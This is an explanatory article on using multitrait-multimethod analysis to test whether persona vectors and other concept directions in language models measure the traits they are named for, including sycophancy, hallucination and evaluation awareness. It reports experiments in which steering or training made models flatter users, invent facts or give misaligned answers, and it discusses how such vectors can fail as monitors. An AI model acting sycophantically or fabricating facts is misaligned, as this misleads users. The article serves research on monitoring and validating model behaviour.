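# Multitrait-multimethod analysis of concept directions in neural networks

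## Concept directions and the question of what they measure

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's internal activations that researchers take to represent a property, or trait, such as honesty or sycophancy. They extract these vectors from language models to detect a trait in a model's behaviour and to strengthen or weaken it. Multitrait-multimethod analysis checks whether a vector represents the trait it is named after. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised the method in 1959 to find out how much of a test score comes from the trait the test is meant to measure and how much from the test's format. To apply it to neural networks, researchers obtain a direction for each of several traits using each of several methods, then compare the resulting vectors with one another.

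### Activations, layers and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a fixed series of steps called layers. Researchers call this list the residual stream because each layer adds to it rather than replacing it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model used in much of this research, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, according to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026).

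Each layer makes two additions. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes the result. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write the two steps as

h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

where h is the token's list of numbers on entering the layer, Attn is attention, MLP is the feed-forward step and LN is a rescaling.

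A list of 3,584 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The linear representation hypothesis, a productive working assumption, holds that many high-level concepts correspond to such arrows, so that moving an activation along the arrow gives it more of the concept. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) builds on the hypothesis but also cites work that found features encoded in more complex, non-linear ways.

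### Extracting a direction for sycophancy

*Persona vectors* (2025), a study led by fellows at the AI company Anthropic, automated the extraction of directions for character traits. The pipeline takes a trait's name and a description in ordinary language, so in principle it can be used for any trait that someone can define. The experiments, in the Qwen and Llama models above, focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), but also covered politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) has since applied the same kind of extraction to 53 traits.

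*Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines sycophancy, for example, as putting user satisfaction first "by emphasizing praise and agreement". A language model uses a description like this to write two sets of instructions for the model under study, one to flatter and agree and the other to give its candid view. It also writes questions that could elicit the trait, such as a user asking for an opinion on a weak business plan. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) followed this recipe for altruism, using five instructions of each kind and 50 questions, which makes 500 combinations of instruction and question.

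The model under study then answers every question under both kinds of instruction. The answers do not always follow the instructions, so a second model rates each one from 0 to 100 for the trait. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the answer meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They ran the remaining answers through the network again, recorded the activations at every layer, and averaged them over the tokens of each answer to get one vector per answer per layer.

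The last step is a subtraction. The direction v at a given layer is the difference in means:

v = (average activation on sycophantic answers) − (average activation on non-sycophantic answers)

Cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, helps explain the subtraction. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, and −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions. Length has no effect, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, have a cosine of 1.

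*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of several kinds of sycophancy, ran a model through about 950 social situations under different personas. Raw activations had a cosine of about 0.99 both between two personas in the same situation and between two situations with the same persona. Almost everything in an activation is common to all the texts, and the trait is only a small shift. Subtracting the activations for one set of answers from those for another removes the common part, but it leaves anything else that differs consistently between the two sets. This causes most of the problems with concept directions.

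Researchers score a new text by taking the dot product of its activation with v. The result is called the projection score. Suppose a network has only two numbers per token, and its activations average (6, 3) on sycophantic answers and (5, 1) on the others. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (1, 2). A new text with activation (4, 3) scores 4×1 + 3×2 = 10. The sycophantic average scores 12 and the other average scores 7, so the new text's score is closer to that of the sycophantic average. A projection score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores along the same vector.

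The recipe leaves several choices open, including which layer to use. Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28, while *Persona Matters* (2026) used one about halfway through each model. That study also computed three versions of every vector, by averaging over the prompt tokens, averaging over the response tokens, or taking only the last prompt token, and used the response average in its experiments. In multitrait-multimethod terms, all such choices belong to the method, meaning any part of the procedure that should not change what the direction stands for.

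### What the vectors are for

Anthropic put persona vectors to three uses, one of which is monitoring. The researchers wrote system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They found that the projection onto the trait's vector was higher for prompts that led to answers showing the trait. The projection rose before the model had written anything, so it can predict whether the answer will show the trait.

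Another use is steering, which adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs, so that a becomes a + βv, where β sets the strength. Anthropic's models flattered the user when steered with the sycophancy vector and invented facts when steered with the hallucination vector. Steering can change decisions as well as tone. In Sun and Zhang's version of the dictator game, where the model divides $100 between itself and another player, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at β = 3. Subtracting the altruism vector had weaker and more erratic effects, so Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be altruism with the sign reversed. Anthropic also steered models towards bad traits during training, on the theory that training would not teach the model a shift that steering already supplied. This limited the traits with little loss of general ability.

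Anthropic also used the vectors to screen training data. It projected real conversations onto them, then trained models on the high-scoring and low-scoring samples. Training on the conversations that scored highest for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models, even after a filter had removed the openly sycophantic conversations.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, November 2026) put screening to a harder test by training a model on two kinds of data containing false facts. One kind came from instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other from describing a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, data from the bare instruction produced more misalignment, meaning more harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions. But the two kinds of data had similar projections on all eight persona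 vectors in the study, so the vectors did not reveal this difference in harm. Both kinds did score higher than true controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness.

### The name and the vector

All three uses depend on the label being accurate. A developer who monitors a "sycophancy" score wants it to measure sycophancy, but the pipeline guarantees only that the vector reflects whatever differed between two sets of text.

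One candidate is general badness. The instructions to be sycophantic, to be evil and to hallucinate all ask the model to behave worse than usual, so each vector could include a component common to all bad behaviour. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.70 to 0.85 between directions from contrasts of this kind for four different values. Anthropic found that training a model on wrong answers to maths problems made it more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. The three traits may really change together, or one broad shift may have been measured as three separate traits.

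The vector may also reflect the wording of the prompts, since every sycophantic answer comes from an instruction to be sycophantic. It may reflect length too, because praise can make an answer longer. Across 1,200 responses from Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.18 between length and judged sycophancy, and 0.55 within one category of prompts. These correlations concern outputs and do not show that any persona vector contains length. But if the sycophantic answers are longer and the network's activations reflect length, a difference in means will include it. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) guards against this by building its directions from sentence pairs matched for length, topic and syntax.

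*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) treats sycophancy as a composite that is easy to confuse with politeness, flattery or positive sentiment. Its dataset has responses at seven levels of sycophancy, and a language model rated each response from 0 to 4 on separate attributes. Flattery, over-eagerness and positive sentiment rose by about 0.83 points per level, while conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15. A direction built from such responses could easily track flattery and enthusiasm more than conformity to the user's beliefs.

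Anthropic cites successful steering as evidence that its vectors do what their names suggest. Such steering shows that a vector has a causal effect on the trait, but not that it affects only that trait. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) built a direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and steered against it. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the unsteered model would agree with either side (cats are better than dogs, dogs are better than cats), and by 14% on established facts, such as that the Earth is round. The usual test would have missed the drop on facts because it uses only the false version of a factual claim, which the model almost never accepted even without steering.

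A vector can steer a model successfully without capturing the whole trait. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a sycophancy persona vector and lowered its judged sycophancy from 80.2 to 38.7. They then gave the model a sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its activations with values from a run under the opposite instruction. Replacing only the component along the vector removed about 30% of the shift towards sycophantic answers, compared with 81% when they replaced the entire activation at that layer.

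The trait itself may need to be split into several. Vennemeyer and colleagues extracted separate directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. The two agreement directions were nearly identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but their cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 across layers. A vector named "sycophancy" could therefore represent agreement of any sort at one layer and something narrower at another.

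### Reliability, validity and accuracy

Psychologists have long had to defend the names of their tests, and their vocabulary also applies to concept directions. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. For a concept direction, it is the agreement between two directions for the same trait, computed by the same method from separate samples. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim that a measure measures what it is named for. Researchers build up this judgement over many studies, and no single coefficient expresses it.

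Two kinds of evidence inform that judgement. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with different measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it does not vary with things it is not supposed to measure. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) applies both ideas to tests of language models, and assesses discriminant validity by looking for an absence of correlation with unrelated constructs. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on social measures built from text embeddings, treats reliability as a prerequisite for validity.

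Agreement between directions computed from separate halves of the items is only a prerequisite for a valid measurement. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to capture whether a model registers that it is being evaluated. Two directions from the same prompt wording and separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings of the same contrast had a cosine of 0.37. A researcher who compared only the halves would have concluded that the measurement was close to perfect.

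High classification accuracy also doesn't establish what a score measures. The usual statistic is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows that a score can have a perfect AUROC and still be affected by a nuisance variable. The argument holds for any nuisance, such as answer length. Let T be 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. One score is T alone, and another is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.6, the mixed score is 1 or 1.6 for sycophantic answers and 0 or 0.6 for the others. Every sycophantic answer still outranks every other answer, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But turning a short answer into a long one without making it more sycophantic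 raises the mixed score by 0.6 and leaves T unchanged.

The same thing happens with real data. Klein trained many linear scores to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', on samples in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 65 of them were statistically equivalent to the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Klein then edited only the gender of the person described. Depending on which of the 65 scores was used, this moved the result by 9% to 42% of the distance between the average surgeon and the average nurse. When the training samples had equal numbers of men and women in each profession, most of the systematic shift disappeared. The persona-vector pipeline has no such balance between trait and instruction, because all the sycophantic examples come from one kind of instruction and all the others come from its opposite.

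A direction's accuracy can also come from surface differences in the test set. Noël found that the standard examples for evaluation awareness contrast synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, so the two groups differ in surface form. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

Accuracy on a test set, even a clean one, measures only how well one direction predicts one trait. Testing convergent validity requires a second method of measuring the same trait, and testing discriminant validity requires a second trait.

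## The multitrait-multimethod matrix in psychology

In the 1950s, researchers who published evidence for a psychological test usually either measured one trait by two methods and reported that the results agreed, or measured several traits by one method and reported how the results correlated. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that either kind of evidence can mislead on its own, and that researchers should measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the people tested.

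### Why agreement between two tests is not enough

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A sociability questionnaire measures sociability through a particular format, and people differ in how they respond to formats. Some agree with most statements whatever the subject, and others choose the answers that make them look good. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the method rather than the trait. Random error tends to lower correlations between tests, but method variance can raise them, and the higher correlations are easy to mistake for evidence of a trait.

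Two sociability questionnaires could agree because they share a method, even if neither measures sociability. Agreement is more convincing when the methods have little in common, such as a questionnaire and ratings by acquaintances. Campbell and Fiske therefore put reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between measurements of a trait by the most similar methods possible, and validity is agreement between measurements of a trait by the most different methods possible.

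Even tests that use very different methods can agree without measuring the trait they are named after. If two tests of "social intelligence" both measure general mental ability, their scores will agree. A researcher can discover this only by also measuring general mental ability and finding that the social tests correlate with it as highly as they do with each other.

The psychologist E. L. Thorndike suspected a method effect in 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. He thought this was unreasonably high and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every rating. But he had only common sense by which to judge how high the correlation should be. When two traits are measured by a single method, a high correlation can mean that the traits are really related or that the method created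 the correlation.

### How the matrix is laid out

Campbell and Fiske explain the matrix with invented data for three traits (A, B and C), each measured by three methods (1, 2 and 3), which makes nine measures. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gives a concrete example of an imagined study of schoolchildren. The traits are self-esteem, self-disclosure and locus of control (how much people believe they control what happens to them), and the methods are a written test, a teacher's rating and a parent's rating. A2 is a teacher's rating of a child's self-esteem.

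| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | | | | |
| B2 | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | | | | |
| C2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) | | | |
| A3 | **0.56** | 0.22 | 0.11 | **0.67** | 0.42 | 0.33 | (0.94) | | |
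| B3 | 0.23 | **0.58** | 0.12 | 0.43 | **0.66** | 0.34 | 0.67 | (0.92) | |
| C3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.45** | 0.34 | 0.32 | **0.58** | 0.58 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The table omits the upper half because it would only repeat the lower half. An ordinary correlation table has 1s on the diagonal, because every measure correlates perfectly with itself, but this one has reliabilities there, in brackets. The bold entries are what psychologists call validities. The remaining entries are two sets of correlations between different traits, which makes four kinds of entry in all.

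| Term in psychology | Plain equivalent | Example | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotrait-monomethod | Reliability | A1 with A1: 0.89 | 9 |
| Monotrait-heteromethod | Same-trait cross-method agreement | A1 with A2: 0.57 | 9 |
| Heterotrait-monomethod | Different-trait same-method overlap | A1 with B1: 0.51 | 9 |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod | Different-trait cross-method overlap | A1 with B2: 0.22 | 18 |

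The difference between two of these entries shows method variance. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate at 0.51 when both scores come from the written test, but at 0.22 when the self-disclosure score comes from the teacher. The traits are the same in both cases, so if the measures are about equally reliable, the extra 0.29 comes from the shared method.

### The criteria applied to the example

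Campbell and Fiske judge such a matrix by four criteria. The one for convergent validity is that correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods should be significantly different from zero and large enough to encourage further study. All nine of these correlations in the example meet this criterion, ranging from 0.45 to 0.67.

The other criteria concern discriminant validity. The correlation between two measures of the same trait by different methods should be higher than the correlation of either one with a measure of a different trait by the other method. A1 and A2 correlate at 0.57, compared with 0.22 for A1 with B2, 0.11 for A1 with C2, 0.22 for B1 with A2 and 0.09 for C1 with A2. All nine same-trait correlations pass this test too. Campbell and Fiske admit that the requirement may look too obvious to state, but they found that published tests frequently failed it.

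A measure should also correlate more highly with the same trait measured by another method than with other traits measured by its own method. A1 passes because it correlates at 0.57 with A2 and 0.56 with A3, but only at 0.51 with B1 and 0.38 with C1. B1 and C1 also pass. A2 fails because it correlates at 0.57 with A1, but at 0.68 with B2 and 0.59 with C2. The other five measures from Methods 2 and 3 fail in the same way. The correlation between A1 and A2 is therefore high enough to meet the criterion for the written test but not for the teacher's rating, which has more method variance. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were probably typical of research on individual differences, and they presented this criterion as an ideal in their summary.

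The last criterion is that the correlations between traits should follow the same pattern whichever methods supply the scores. The correlations for A with B, A with C and B with C are 0.51, 0.38 and 0.37 within Method 1, and 0.68, 0.59 and 0.58 within Method 2. When Method 1 supplies the first score in each pair and Method 2 the second, the correlations are 0.22, 0.11 and 0.11. Their sizes differ greatly between methods, but the correlation between A and B is always the largest.

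Methods can also share variance. Different traits correlate at 0.32 or more between Methods 2 and 3, but at only 0.09 to 0.23 between Method 1 and either of the others. Teachers and parents, for example, might both be influenced by how well a child does at school. The correlation of 0.67 between A2 and A3 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It exceeds the average of its four comparison entries by 0.29, while the 0.57 between A1 and A2 exceeds its average by 0.41. Campbell and Fiske concluded that this kind of relative evidence is perhaps all researchers can hope for in practice.

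Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper lists four criteria, but some later authors count five. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, list the same four. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, attribute five to Campbell and Fiske. Their fifth is that overlap between different traits measured by the same method should have a similar average level in every method, which they describe as a corollary of the criterion about patterns. Trochim also counts five, but his fifth is that reliabilities should be the highest entries in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske say elsewhere in their 1959 paper that there is a problem if a test correlates with other traits as highly as with itself, but they don't include this among their four criteria.

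### How real tests performed

Campbell and Fiske then arranged data from existing studies in the same form, and most of the results were poor. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, nearly as high as the ratings' reliabilities. The rating and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Across the two methods, only school drive correlated more strongly with itself than with the other traits.

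In another study, 57 people gave their attitudes to their father, their boss and their peers, once in an interview and once on a checklist of descriptive traits. Attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64 within the interview, which on its own might have confirmed a theory that people have a general attitude to authority. But when one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss didn't agree either, with a correlation of −0.10.

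The social intelligence test failed because it overlapped too much with mental alertness. Its subtests on memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, generally lower than their correlations with subtests of mental alertness. When Campbell and Fiske rearranged these data to treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity. What counts as a trait and what counts as a method depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, a tendency to agree with every statement is an unwanted method effect in a test of sociability but the trait being measured in a study of acquiescence.

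The best data came from an assessment of 124 clinical psychology students on 22 traits, with ratings from staff, teammates and the students themselves. For 13 traits, different sources' ratings of the same trait correlated significantly more strongly than their ratings of different traits, and this held for all three pairs of sources. But even the best traits had exceptions. Students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at 0.48 with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness, and at only 0.46 with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness.

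Campbell and Fiske concluded that tests rarely meet all the criteria and that method variance usually exceeds trait variance. They had not searched the literature exhaustively, so their conclusion does not give a failure rate for psychological tests in general. But they had not picked out bad examples, and they knew of several unpublished studies with similar results.

When two methods disagree about a trait, Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations: neither method measures it, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Two clearly different methods are enough to show convergence, but a study can show that a trait is distinct only from the other traits in its matrix. Social poise, for example, would be easy to distinguish from an interest in art and much harder to distinguish from leadership. Campbell and Fiske advise including at least two traits that theory predicts to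 be unrelated, and methods with no obvious reason to share variance.

### From inspection to factor models

Campbell and Fiske offered no overall statistic in their 1959 paper. They thought summary statistics were premature and that researchers should inspect the matrix to decide which methods to replace and which concepts to sharpen. Schmitt and Stults (1986) group the early objections into three kinds. First, inspection doesn't measure how closely a matrix meets the criteria, so two readers can disagree. Second, it doesn't systematically account for unequal reliability, although Campbell and Fiske had warned about this. If A2 is unreliable, its correlation with A1 falls, and the correlation between A1 and B1 then looks like a larger method effect than it is. Some critics proposed correcting each correlation for unreliability before inspecting the matrix. Third, the criteria assume, without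 saying so, that methods are unrelated to one another and to the traits, and that a method affects every trait equally.

A simple way to summarize a matrix is to average each kind of entry. In an example from Schmitt and Stults, five raters judged employees on four aspects of performance. The average correlation was 0.42 for the same aspect across raters, 0.52 for different aspects with the same rater, and 0.29 when both differed. The 0.29 is an estimate of a general component common to all the ratings. Subtracting it from the other two averages gives 0.13 for the trait and 0.23 for the rater, so the rater mattered more than the aspect of performance. The remaining 0.35, out of a total of 1, combines random error with effects specific to one rater's view of one aspect. Each figure describes the whole matrix, so the calculation can't be used to tell which measures are good.

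Confirmatory factor analysis estimates the components for each measure separately. It treats every score as a sum:

x = aT + bM + e

Here T is the person's level of the trait, M is their level on a method factor (such as a tendency to agree with statements), and e is everything else, including random error. The loadings a and b measure how strongly the trait and the method affect the score x. If x, T and M have a variance of 1 and T, M and e are uncorrelated, a² is the share of the variance in x from the trait and b² is the share from the method. The researcher specifies which measures share a trait or a method, and a program searches for the loadings and factor correlations that best reproduce the observed matrix.

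Suppose for simplicity that all measures have the same a and b, that any two traits correlate at t and that any two methods correlate at m. The model then predicts three correlations:

same trait, different methods = a² + b²m

different traits, same method = a²t + b²

different traits, different methods = a²t + b²m

If the observed values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, one solution is that the trait accounts for 50% of the variance and the method for 30%, with traits correlated at 0.2 and methods uncorrelated. Another solution fits exactly as well, with the trait and the method accounting for 40% each, traits uncorrelated and methods correlated at 0.25. The model has four unknowns and only three equations, so more data cannot show which solution is correct. Statisticians call such a model unidentified.

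Brannick and Spector (1990), in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, fitted a model with correlated traits and correlated methods to 18 published matrices. The program failed to converge for 12 of them, and 17 of the 18 results contained impossible values, such as correlations above 1 or negative variances. The one usable solution still differed significantly from the data. Small samples were not the main cause, since only two of the eight matrices based on more than 200 people converged, and one of those had impossible values.

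Brannick and Spector also ran simulations in which they knew the true values. The program never recovered those values when the trait loadings were all equal within each method and the method loadings were too, as in the example above. Exact equality is unlikely in real data, but the program also failed on some sets of unequal values, and a slight error in a single assumption could prevent convergence.

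Correlated traits and correlated methods can also be hard to tell apart when researchers interpret a matrix. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. Another psychologist had attributed 61% of the test's systematic variance to a general factor. That factor might be real skill, because people with workshop experience know about both subjects. It might equally be something common to both kinds of question, such as a multiple-choice format or how hard people try in tests. Campbell and Fiske thought that researchers could settle the matter only by using more distinct traits and methods.

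### Simpler models and multiplicative effects

One response was to remove the method factors. The correlated-uniqueness model keeps the trait factors and lets the leftover parts of the scores, the e terms, correlate whenever two measures share a method. Marsh and Bailey compared it with the general model on 255 matrices constructed from real data. The general model reached a proper solution for 24% of them and the correlated-uniqueness model for 99%. The correlated-uniqueness model achieves this by assuming that methods don't correlate with one another, so if teachers and parents share a bias, it counts that bias as trait variance.

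*A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* removes only one method factor. The researcher chooses one method as the standard, say the written test, and defines each trait as what that method measures. The remaining method factors represent how teachers' and parents' ratings differ from those predicted from the written test. This makes the model easier to estimate, but the trait includes any bias in the written test, and a different standard would give a different trait. The choice is hard to defend unless there is reason to think the standard is more accurate than the other methods.

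All these models assume that sharing a method adds to the correlation between two measures. Campbell and O'Connell proposed in 1967 that it might multiply the correlation instead. A rater who believes that assertive people are talkative may exaggerate a real relationship between those traits without creating one between unrelated traits. In the direct product model, which the statistician Michael Browne developed in 1984, the correlation between two error-free measures is the correlation between their traits times the correlation between their methods.

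In the multiplicative model, if two methods correlate at 0.6, traits that correlate at 0.5 within a method will correlate at 0.3 across methods, while traits that correlate at 0.1 will fall only to 0.06. An additive effect would lower both correlations by the same amount. Campbell and Fiske's hypothetical matrix follows the additive pattern: the three trait correlations are 0.29, 0.27 and 0.26 lower between Methods 1 and 2 than within Method 1, although they start from different levels. In *The Direct Product Model for the Mtmm Matrix*, Wothke and Browne (1990) rewrote the multiplicative model in a form that ordinary factor-analysis programs could fit.

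### Latent correlations

Marsh and colleagues return to the original criteria but apply them to correlations corrected for random measurement error. They fit a measurement model in which several questionnaire items serve as indicators of each combination of trait and method. What the items have in common becomes a latent variable, free of the random error in any one item. The correlations between latent variables form the matrix, and the program calculates a standard error for any difference between its entries, so researchers can test each criterion statistically. The model doesn't divide scores into trait and method factors, so it avoids most of the convergence problems.

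Their example uses data on 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The traits were self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement. The school subjects mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology took the place of methods. The average correlation was 0.43 for the same trait in different subjects, 0.39 for different traits in the same subject and 0.15 when both differed. The first average was only 0.04 higher than the second, but with so many students even that small difference was statistically significant.

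Individual traits differed widely from these averages. Achievement correlated at about 0.75 across subjects and had little relationship with motivation. Self-concept correlated at 0.34 across subjects but at 0.77 with intrinsic motivation in the same subject, so it clearly failed the criterion that the traits narrowly passed on average. Being able to compare traits this way within one matrix is an advantage over the additive factor models, which, as Marsh and colleagues point out, cannot detect interactions between particular traits and particular methods.

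The measurement model in this approach must fit the data, and Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three items for each latent variable and more than 200 people. Their own data had only one indicator per subject for achievement and for aspirations. They also treat traits and methods as equally meaningful, which makes sense for school subjects, since confidence in physics is different from confidence in biology. But school subjects are not ways of measuring, and students reported every trait except achievement by questionnaire in all five subjects. The model allows for some effects of similar wording. However, the correction removes only random error, so a general habit of giving favourable answers would affect all the items alike and remain in the latent correlations.

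## What replaces the correlation in activation space

Every entry in Campbell and Fiske's matrix is a correlation across people. A single neural network provides no sample of people, so researchers building the matrix for concept directions must first decide what to put in its cells.

Researchers can replace the correlation in three ways. The first is to compute the cosine between two directions, which requires only the vectors. The second is to project the same held-out texts (texts not used to extract the directions) onto both directions and correlate the two sets of scores. The texts then take the place of people. The third is to steer the model with each direction and compare the effects on its behaviour, although *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different vectors can have equivalent effects.

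The cosine between two vectors equals the correlation between their coordinates if each vector's coordinates average zero. In effect, the 3,584 coordinates of a Qwen2.5-7B activation replace the people in a conventional multitrait-multimethod study. But the cosine ignores how much each coordinate varies when the model processes real text, so it can be a poor guide to whether two directions give similar scores.

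### The correlation between projection scores

Let h be the activation for a text, μ the average activation over the held-out texts, and w1 and w2 two directions. The text's projection scores are w1ᵀh and w2ᵀh, where wᵀh is another way of writing the dot product of w and h. The scores differ from their averages by w1ᵀ(h − μ) and w2ᵀ(h − μ). Their covariance is the average product of these two differences:

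cov = average of w1ᵀ(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀw2 = w1ᵀΣw2

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the variances of the two scores are w1ᵀΣw1 and w2ᵀΣw2. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so

r = w1ᵀΣw2 / √(w1ᵀΣw1 · w2ᵀΣw2)

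Removing Σ from this formula leaves the ordinary cosine. The score correlation is therefore a cosine weighted by the activation covariance. It equals the ordinary cosine for every pair of directions only if all coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated numbers per token, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. Then Σ is the diagonal matrix diag(100, 1). Take w1 = (0.6, 0.8) and w2 = (0.6, −0.8), which both have length 1. Their cosine is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so they seem mildly opposed. The covariance of their scores is 0.36 × 100 − 0.64 × 1 = 35.36, and each score has a variance of 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 1 = 36.64, so the correlation is 35.36/36.64 ≈ 0.97. The directions give the second number opposite signs, but it varies so little that both scores depend almost entirely on the first.

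Directions with a high cosine can also have uncorrelated scores. In the same network, the directions (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores have a correlation of exactly 0. A researcher who looked only at the cosine would conclude that two methods had found the same direction, although a text's score on one gives no linear information about its score on the other.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use the same formula under the name "Mahalanobis cosine similarity". They trained linear probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect several kinds of falsehood, including false statements about the world, logical errors and lies told to please a user. They then tested each probe on the other datasets. The weighted cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in the resulting AUROCs, while the ordinary cosine explained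 56%. Activations in this model have 8,192 coordinates, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupied fewer than 100 dimensions, so probes can differ greatly along the thousands of remaining dimensions with almost no effect on their scores.

Part of this result was inevitable, because each probe separated its own dataset almost perfectly, and any other probe whose scores correlated with its scores on that dataset had to separate it well too. But the comparison does show how badly an ordinary cosine can predict whether two directions will work similarly as monitors. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted cosine always explained at least 95% of the variation, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

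### Choosing the texts

The correlation between two directions' scores depends on the texts as well as on the directions. Suppose one direction measures sycophancy perfectly, another measures dishonesty perfectly, and their cosine is 0. If the sycophantic texts in the held-out set also tend to be dishonest, the scores will still correlate. Correlations in psychology similarly depend on which people are tested. The best texts for testing discriminant validity are a set in which the traits vary independently, including some texts that are sycophantic but honest and others that are dishonest but not sycophantic.

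The texts should also be ones that neither direction was extracted from. Two directions extracted from the same answers can both pick up quirks of those answers, which makes their scores agree more closely on those answers than on other texts. Using more held-out texts reduces the sampling error in the correlation, but not the error in the directions themselves, which depends on how many examples the researcher used to extract them.

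Score correlations are more practical than cosines for comparing directions from different layers, because each text has a score at both layers. A cosine between layers requires an explicit map from one space to the other, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

### The causal inner product

The dot product is an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. Weighting by Σ gives another. Training does not determine which inner product is right for comparing concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show this for the last step of a language model in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. At this step, the model takes the dot product of a vector λ, which represents the text so far, with a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. It converts the results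 into probabilities for the next word. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose would leave all the dot products, and therefore the predictions, the same. But the cosines between concepts would generally change.

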